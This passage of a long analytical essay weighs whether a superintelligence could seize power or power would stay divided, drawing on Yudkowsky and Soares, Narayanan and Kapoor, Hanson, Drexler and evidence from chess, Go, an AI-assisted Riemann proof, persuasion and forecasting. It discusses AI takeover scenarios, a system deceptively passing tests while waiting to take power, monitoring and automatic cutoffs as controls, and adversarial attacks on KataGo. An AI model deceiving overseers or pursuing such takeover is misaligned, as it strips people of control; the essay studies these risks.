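The hopeful result also depends heavily on the assumption that T is larger than s, meaning that the system gets more from taxing people than it could get without them. Suppose that after taking the mines it could run them with robots and get 120 tonnes a year. It would then do better by removing people, however patient it was, and patience would make it more willing to spend years building the robots.

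Thompson defends the assumption with the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence could mine zinc better than people, its time might be better spent designing machines, so it would gain by leaving the mining to people. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that people also use land and sunlight. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that their labour is worth more than those resources, just as it didn't guarantee that horses' work would be worth more than their hay once there were cars.

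Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light. He compares asking for that share to asking a man with 170 billion dollars for 77 dollars, which the man could easily afford but would still need a reason to pay. Caring about people even a little might give a system such a reason, since Yudkowsky estimates that keeping every human body running takes only 800 gigawatts. This dispute, too, therefore depends on what goals the system would have.

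The forum essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* finds a different flaw in the appeal to Ricardo, whose model lets each country refuse to trade and support itself. If one country conquers the other, it may still divide the work efficiently, but whether the conquered people benefit depends on what the conqueror wants. Thompson's demand for payment in advance has the same weakness, because people can hold out only if the system leaves them enough land to live on.

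Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But they would have little to offer a system that needed nothing from them. Trade would probably protect people best in the early years, while robots were scarce, and least once the system had built enough of them.

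### Why nobody corrects the problem

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to show that AI could do terrible harm, then explain why people would fail to stop it and why no group anywhere would survive and adapt. A financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not be enough to make the case.

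Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not intervene after the first serious failure, because nobody would be left to make a second attempt. Kraus doubts that the world would be so unprepared, because job losses, autonomous weapons and AI-enabled scams could alarm the public long before then. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity isn't good at reacting to shocks, a claim that Kraus says would need a book of its own.

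They can also explain why remote communities wouldn't survive. A system that wanted as much energy as possible would eventually take the sunlight those communities depend on, without having to hunt anyone down. But this requires industry on the scale of a planet or larger, which is a much stronger assumption than the system winning a war. Karnofsky's argument requires weaker assumptions, since he counts enslavement or forcible containment as defeat.

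However many decisions people delegate to AI, Sienicki and Sienicki say this amounts to gradual disempowerment only if people have also lost any realistic way of taking those decisions back. In the river example, the government might still be able to replace its AI system with another or manage the water without one. That would be much harder if the last engineers who understood the pumps had retired twenty years earlier.

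## The view that power would stay divided

Nobody rules the world today, and even dictators have to reckon with their generals and their neighbours. Some people expect this to stay true however capable AI becomes. They give four largely separate reasons: people will also have AI to help them, new ideas spread, superhuman ability may be divided among many systems, and there are limits to what intelligence can achieve in politics.

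A reason to doubt one route to domination may not apply to another. For example, even if no machine ever escapes human control, a president could still use obedient robots to overpower parliament.

### People with AI as the right comparison

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades and with people in control. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

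The comparison between gorillas and people puts animals, humans and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power is what matters, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Human power has grown enormously with hardly any change in human biology. A hunter of 20,000 years ago had much the same brain as an engineer who can dam a river, but the engineer has better knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more tool, so they compare it with people who have its help, and find no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

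Chess is an obvious counterexample, since a grandmaster working with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed and think few real tasks are like chess. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and leave people in charge of the plant. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance limits performance in many other tasks, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have since tested AI at both.

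Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution gives us no reason to expect humans to be anywhere near the limit at forecasting elections. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant people aided by better polls, training and software, which improve human forecasts too. The reply is fair, but it could make their prediction impossible to refute. A team that can use any tool can always match an AI by copying its forecast, which is why Genewein and colleagues limited their human experts to the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is testable only because they say that trained teams will need just relatively simple tools.

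### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a new ability takes a long time to change the world. Somebody has to turn it into a product, users have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to adapt. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could collect better data only by letting imperfect cars onto real roads, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing itself, surpassed every human within hours.

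Mistakes slow adoption further. An American software company sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing depended partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

Slow adoption matters for power because a system can't misuse authority that nobody has given it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust AI with small decisions before large ones, and to shut down systems that handle the small ones badly. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that passes every such test because it is waiting for a chance to take power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that inspectors can use AI too and can look inside the system. They would rely less on giving AI the right goals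 than on limiting its access, monitoring it and cutting it off automatically when it crosses a limit.

People who expect domination can reasonably reply that a leader needs only a research laboratory, an army and some factories to use its AI, not hospitals and law firms. AI laboratories adopt their own models almost at once, as Anthropic has with its research agents. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and in their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* they accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Slow adoption may therefore protect rival states less than it protects jobs in fields such as law.

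Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify the environment, which measures how much humanity can do but not who gets their way when people disagree. Even if people with AI can always match AI alone, people with last year's AI might be no match for people with this year's. Narayanan and Kapoor do worry that some people will use AI to concentrate power, so they oppose limiting control of powerful models to a few people. But governments may not follow this recommendation.

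People might also keep control in name only. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to leave most of their big decisions to AI. An executive who always took the AI's advice would be much like the grandmaster with the chess engine.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply by another critic, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

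### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor's guide denied that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence. They argued that the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside those systems, so a better technical design can't remove them. They also thought AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. In a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if somebody achieved self-improving AI.

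By July 2026 Narayanan had moved that condition from the footnote into his main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI, which he now said people should take seriously. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI.

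They have conceded some points about what AI agents can do, but not about AI research. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues complained that Google had released neither the code nor the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines. But they agreed that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. Their *At a glance* lists an essay from August, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which is based on two case studies.

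Their May 2026 essay adds a reason to expect divided power even if adoption is fast. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are widely known, and they think rival states can match the best models within months. A lead of a few months might still be enough if the leader's AI was improving very quickly.

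### Many small innovations

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts much more of the case for dramatic change. He debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a single AI improving so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson thought machines able to do human work might make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of years. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single project outgrowing the rest.

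In his view a capable mind consists of many separate tools and a great deal of knowledge, so progress comes from thousands of small discoveries in different places. Most of them leak out, or their owners sell them because selling pays better than keeping them secret. If researchers make 1,000 discoveries in a year and each improves AI by 0.1 per cent, together they make it about 2.7 times as good. A project that made 100 of them, kept those secret and used everyone else's would end the year only about 10 per cent ahead. If a single discovery had produced the whole improvement, its finder could have had AI about 2.7 times as good as anyone else's.

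Hanson also imagined a company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to build tools that help it build better tools. It plans to keep the tools secret for a few years and then take over one industry after another. Few investors would believe this, and Hanson pointed out that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s. Engelbart's laboratory invented the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, partly to speed up its own work. Other companies made fortunes from these ideas, but the laboratory never outgrew other organizations.

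Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped his researchers share their work but didn't make them cleverer. An AI that became better at designing AI would improve the researcher as well as the tools. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny change turned a reaction that died out into one that grew by itself. If each improvement to an AI led on average to 0.9 further improvements, one discovery would produce about ten in all and then progress would stop. If each led to 1.1, progress could keep accelerating until good ideas became harder to find. We could learn little about what happens above that threshold from many years below it.

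He also doubted that discoveries would spread so easily between AI projects, since a skill one system had learned might be useless to a system with a different design. Adherents of the dominance doctrine add that AI could relieve hardware shortages by designing better chips, according to Amadori and colleagues. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader extend its advantage indefinitely, though his paper on the AI race is called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

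Later events partly support both men. One general kind of model, trained on a huge range of text, learns both law and programming, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a few powerful insights. But Google researchers published the design behind these models, the transformer, in 2017, and nearly all of Google's rivals built on it, much as Hanson would have expected. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that AI companies are becoming less willing to share their methods. If so, ideas may be less likely to spread now than they were over the past decade.

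### Superhuman services with no single mind

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the assumption that superhuman ability would belong to one mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligence could, including developing new services.

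A government that wanted to rebuild its electricity grid could use one service to forecast demand, another to design the lines, another to check the design for faults and another to draft the contracts. Each might be far better than any human engineer or lawyer, but it would receive a task and a budget, deliver its result and stop. None would need a plan for the country, and a neighbouring government could hire the same services.

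Drexler thought AI research could work in the same way. One service would propose designs, another would write the training code, and a third would run the tests, so an intelligence explosion could happen without any system improving itself.

Other writers think a distributed superintelligence already exists. The economist Glen Weyl argues in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are all superintelligences. He also thinks digital systems become more dangerous and less useful when they are separated from people. In October 2026 the American research organisation RAND published an essay arguing that millions of models and agents together have abilities that no single model has, and already amount to a superintelligence.

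These are loose uses of the word "superintelligence". Bostrom's collective superintelligence must far exceed any existing organisation, so no existing corporation qualifies. A network of AI systems can do things that none of its parts can do alone, but this is also true of a postal service and doesn't make the network superintelligent.

The RAND essay is more useful as a warning to anyone reassured by divided power. It describes the spread of AI as dangerous in itself, because models are cheap to run, easy to copy and already largely uncontrolled. Governments that regulate only a few leading companies would miss most of these models. In the example of the town and the river, thousands of separate systems could deprive the residents of water as completely as one could.

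A common objection to Drexler is that customers will prefer a system that does the whole job. A government that has to coordinate forty services will be glad to replace them with one, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such end-to-end automation "an ever-present temptation". Drexler wrote before ChatGPT, and companies have since built general models that can both draft a contract and design a circuit. But a general model can still do limited jobs, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

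Ownership is a harder problem for the view that services would keep power divided. A company that owned all forty services, or the data centres that ran them, could rule through them as easily as through a single mind. Drexler gives a good reason to doubt that superhuman ability must come with an agent that wants power for itself. But how many people or states would own that ability depends mainly on who controls the hardware and the best models.

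### What intelligence can achieve in politics

The political commentator Richard Hanania thinks intelligence has diminishing returns. He once asked whether a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, could overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. The case that it couldn't is that political success depends heavily on trust, position and luck, and beyond a certain point, more intelligence doesn't help to secure them. An official rises, for example, because a powerful patron trusts him, because he holds the right post when a vacancy opens, and because a rival happens to fall ill.

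Luck alone can severely limit what skill can achieve. Suppose an official needs five promotions in a row to reach the top, and even a flawless politician has only a 50% chance of each because the outcome also depends on events that nobody can predict. The flawless politician would have a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the top.

Hanania then printed his readers' objections in *Comments on "Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?"*. He thought the most important was that killing people is easier than controlling them. A machine that could destroy the party's leaders, or credibly threaten to, wouldn't need to rise through the party's ranks. Hanania had argued that society is too complex for any mind to predict well enough to control. One reader answered that a driver can cross America without predicting what every other motorist will do, and that a president can kill millions of people with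 nuclear weapons without understanding any of them. Hanania gave up the argument from complexity, though he hoped that closing off the easiest routes to mass killing might buy time.

Other readers argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than ours might be able to work on ten thousand people at once. An AI could also partly overcome luck by backing many people. If it secretly backed 100 officials who each had a one-in-32 chance of reaching the top, at least one would succeed about 96 per cent of the time. But this assumes that their chances are independent, and a party that caught one of them would start looking for the others.

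Diminishing returns to intelligence protect a government much better against an outsider that has only intelligence than against a president, who already holds power and whose officers are used to obeying him.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related doubt about whether intelligence brings every skill that matters. It breaks Bostrom's argument into premises, one of which is that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the book, the support for this premise comes from a fast takeoff and from the six superpowers. The post's author thinks Bostrom makes both seem likely only by switching between three meanings of "intelligence":

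| Meaning of "intelligence" | Fast takeoff | All six superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at most or all human cognitive tasks | Highly unlikely | Highly likely |
| A single measurable quantity, rather like IQ | Likely | Highly unlikely |
| Skill at prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely |

The table has no row in which both outcomes are likely. A machine with every human ability would have the superpowers, but it might have to improve dozens of unrelated skills one by one. If a machine only became better at planning, it could improve without learning to win over politicians.

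One commenter replied that an AI could improve several skills at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability. The author also admits that the ratings in the table are vague and subjective. Even if the ratings are right and takeoff is slow, a machine with all six superpowers might still gain a decisive advantage if its rivals were far enough behind.

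### Signs that would distinguish the arguments

The four arguments lead us to expect different things, some of which we could observe long before anyone built a superintelligence:

| Reason for expecting divided power | What we should see if it is sound | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People will have AI's help, and adoption is slow | Trained teams with simple tools keep up with the best AI at forecasting, and organisations take years to hand over important decisions | AI beats such teams by a wide margin, or armies hand over major decisions within months |
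| Progress comes from many small innovations that spread | Leading projects stay close together and rely on one another's discoveries | One project pulls steadily further ahead using discoveries it has kept secret |
| Superhuman ability is spread across many systems | Customers get superhuman results by combining limited services from different owners | A single owner's general system replaces most of those services |
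| Intelligence has diminishing returns in politics | Parties and governments with much better AI advice win little more often than their opponents | They keep winning, even against opponents with more money and better connections |

Some of these signs would be ambiguous. Companies might stay close for years and then separate within months once AI did most of the research, so a close race today is better evidence against an early winner than against a later one. A party with better AI advice might win because it was richer and could also afford more advertising.

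The political signs could also be misleading if an AI or its owner meant to use force. An AI could have a weapon capable of killing most of its opponents even if it had failed every time it tried to influence an election.

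## How far above the best humans a mind can be

Narayanan and Kapoor think skilled people are already close to the limit at tasks such as forecasting, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to outclass people at nearly everything. How far a mind can surpass the best humans depends on the task. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even the cleverest possible mind could only draw with her. But a calculator beats every mathematician at multiplying ten-digit numbers. The two sides disagree about whether the tasks that matter for power are more like noughts and crosses or more like multiplication.

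### Chess ratings

Chess has a numerical scale of skill, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the rating gap and E is the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A gap of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 0.64, a gap of 400 gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99.

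Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. The best chess engines are rated above 3600, though those ratings come from games between engines and are only roughly comparable to human ratings. If the true gap is 800 points, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, for example by drawing two and losing the rest.

Chess skill seems to have a limit well above the level of the best human, and engines may be close to it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and the top engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side.

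### Giving a grandmaster a piece

A rating gap predicts how often the better player wins an even contest. Power struggles are rarely even, so it is more useful to know how large a handicap greater skill can overcome. Chess players have tested this by making engines start with fewer pieces.

In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with handicaps such as a missing pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost one. But in 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it began each game without a knight, which is worth about three pawns.

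We can use Elo's formula to estimate what the knight was worth. Suppose Komodo was 1,000 points stronger than Smerdon. Without a handicap, Smerdon could have expected about one point from 300 games. With the handicap he scored five out of six, as the formula predicts for a player 280 points stronger than his opponent, so the knight was worth something like 1,300 points. Six games are too few for a precise figure, but the effect is too large for luck to explain most of it.

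The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions of it for these games, and those versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. That works poorly for a player who starts out losing and needs the opponent to make mistakes. So an engine can get better at beating people without getting closer to perfect play.

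A knight is only about a thirteenth of the material each side starts with. No engine could beat a competent club player if the engine had only a king, because a king alone can't give checkmate.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Superhuman programs can also have weaknesses that a human would not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones that could be captured, rather than winning by playing Go well. KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save it.

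People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues then tried three defences. They trained KataGo on examples of the trick, put it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and trained a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

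The attacks on KataGo should make us doubt that a system which is superhuman on average is superhuman in every situation. They are less encouraging for anyone who has to resist a hostile superintelligence, because the attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked and it didn't learn from its losses. A government might get that much practice against a system if it had its own copy, but probably not otherwise.

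### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has no end point and no known upper limit. In *After Math*, a response to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Ten weeks later, a more famous problem was solved.

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The position of the zeros determines how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the estimate is about 78,628. If Riemann was right, the estimate can't be off by more than about 550 there, and a similar bound holds however far we count.

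On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He also claimed to have proved a generalised version, which covers a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the language that OpenAI had used to check its own proof.

Few people had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems by the end of the year. Experts who misjudged the timing this badly may also misjudge the limits of AI's abilities.

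### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method relies on polynomials that are zero several times over at a single point. For example, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2, which we can detect by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because a number such as 12 can't be differentiated in the same way.

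The proof imitates these repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a trillion would use a chain of about a million lifts.

Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) credits Claude with the whole idea. In a long passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that earlier ideas "led us" to examine such chains. He says he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

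The mathematician Steven Strogatz also thought Alpöge had played a central role, by telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a press report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. But Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

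Narayanan and Kapoor could count this as a success for a person with AI's help. The early stages fit that view better than the later ones. By the end, Alpöge was much like a grandmaster who plays his engine's moves without knowing why they are good.

### How people checked 17 million lines

Nobody has read the whole proof. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step against fixed logical rules, so people only have to make sure that the kernel is sound and that the code proves the right theorem. A day after the announcement, volunteers had satisfied themselves on four points, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

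1. The statement is correct. Alpöge used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement and not some easier one. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
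4. The steps are valid. Several checkers accepted them, including some that third parties wrote in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

The volunteers ran the last check on an inert export, in case the original files contained malicious code. They also had to rule out skipped steps in the proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that an author who lacks a step in Lean can type "sorry" and carry on as if it were proved. Maier reports that a search of the code found no such gaps and no added assumptions.

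Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, and that a second, independently written kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems without finding an error. The proof could still be wrong, but only if several separately written programs all had bugs that happened to let it through. That risk is much smaller than the one mathematicians normally accept when a few referees read a long paper.

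Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, and his colleagues used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. This version also passed Rubinstein's checks. The original length was therefore a poor guide to the argument's difficulty. Many newspapers repeated a figure of 250,000 pages for a written version, which was also a poor guide. Alpöge later said this figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

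### What nobody can yet explain

Mathematicians know the theorem is true but can't yet give a satisfying account of why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide, with help from several AI models, meant to explain the argument in traditional terms. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright.

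Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes longer write-ups by other people, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, both made largely with AI, and reports that no independent human review of either was complete. In early December James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, said no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

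People may soon understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. If the Riemann proof can be simplified in a similar way, it will turn out to contain an idea that people could have had but didn't. If mathematicians are still struggling to understand it in ten years, that would be the first good evidence of reasoning that people can verify but not follow.

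An AI's work can give people power even if they don't understand it. A government, for example, can use a weapon design without understanding how an AI arrived at it. Some critics think a proof that nobody understands has missed the point, and they may be right about what mathematics is for. Eugenia Cheng compares the AI's Riemann result to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from.

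The theorem itself gives nobody much power. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming it was true. Anyone who needed it in practice could assume it too.

### Whether it took a better mind or a faster one

The proof would be strong evidence of superhuman quality if no person could have found one. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

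If Masullo's approach works, a single person was able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed. The dated steps in Alpöge's note run from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks, so Masullo has taken roughly a hundred times as long. This comparison overstates Claude's speed, because Alpöge had worked with it on related mathematics for months beforehand. If Masullo's proof fails, we will still know only that nobody managed it in 167 years, which doesn't show that it was beyond human ability.

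A clearer example of speed alone came shortly before. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, funded by a multi-year grant, to translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude finished the translation in eleven days. Buzzard could presumably have done it too, given enough time and help.

Mathematicians also disagree about how new the ideas are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined things that people had already toyed with. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the full proof struck him, at first glance, as completely different. He called it "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the earlier result. Nobody understands the full proof, so his impression of it may change.

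### Persuasion

Persuasion has brought down governments, so an AI's skill at it matters for power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when told how to argue. They were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

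In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, since a threefold advantage over professionals is large. Giving to charity is only a mild case of acting against one's own interests, though, because many donors are glad to have given.

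A threefold advantage in persuasion can still leave most people unmoved. Suppose a canvasser asks 100 people who wouldn't otherwise donate, and persuades two of them. A system three times as effective would persuade six and fail with the other 94. That advantage could decide a close election, especially if the system could talk to every voter at once. But it would be of little use to someone who needed one particular general to betray his country, if that general had strong reasons to refuse.

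Nobody has shown whether a mind could talk anybody into anything, and researchers can't ethically test whether an AI can persuade people to ruin themselves. Persuasion is therefore one of the tasks with the least evidence about the upper limit of ability, even though it is also one where that limit matters most.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems predict the same events. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of several hundred entrants. An AI system has since won the Cup. That single win is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting.

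It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because luck has a large effect on forecasting contests. One common way to score a forecast, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

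Suppose the best forecast anyone could make from the available information is that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 per cent expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and one who says 60 per cent expects 0.22. In both cases, 0.21 of the score comes from uncertainty that the available information leaves unresolved, which no amount of intelligence can reduce.

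The gap between these two forecasters is so small that it would take about 340 independent questions of this kind to show it at the usual standard of significance, and a seasonal Cup has far fewer. An AI winning season after season would be much more convincing.

The formula also shows that a superintelligence could not improve on a forecast of p with the same information. But it could gather more, and if it read the private messages of every minister in a cabinet, it might learn that the event was 95 per cent likely. The best forecasters of coups and wars may therefore be those with the best spies, which would give an advantage to governments and to anyone who can hack them.

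### Chaos, computation and experiment

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose that errors double every two days and that the forecast becomes useless after ten. If we measured the starting conditions ten times more precisely, the errors would need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast would last another 6.6 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add 20 days, and a million times would add only 40. In the real atmosphere the gain would probably be smaller still, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster.

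A superintelligence could not overcome this limit on prediction by reasoning better, but it might not need exact predictions to get the outcome it wants. For example, an engineer who runs a dam can hold back the water without knowing which day it will rain.

Some problems are impossible for any computer to solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Other problems are solvable in principle but take far too long. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion values every second would need about ten trillion years to finish, and one a million times faster would still need ten million years.

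These limits protect less than they seem to. Turing's result is about all possible programs, but an attacker usually cares about only one. Nobody has proved that trying every key is the only way to break a modern cipher, so a brilliant mathematician might find a shortcut. A skilled attacker might also steal the key, which would be quicker than breaking the cipher.

Finally, some questions can only be answered by observation. If two theories of a material agree with every measurement so far, no amount of thought can show which is right. A better mind would still choose better experiments. Suppose a fault in a jet engine has one cause, and there are a million equally likely candidates. An engineer who checks them one at a time will need about half a million tests on average. An engineer who could design tests that each ruled out half of the remaining candidates would need 20, and no mind could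 be sure of finding the cause with fewer tests of that kind. If each test took a month and depended on the result of the previous one, the work would take 20 months.

### Wang's case that intelligence is no longer the obstacle

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, said that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap quotes him as writing that the gaps that keep models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field "are no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". By "plumbing" he presumably means connecting a model to the data, tools and permissions it needs to do a job.

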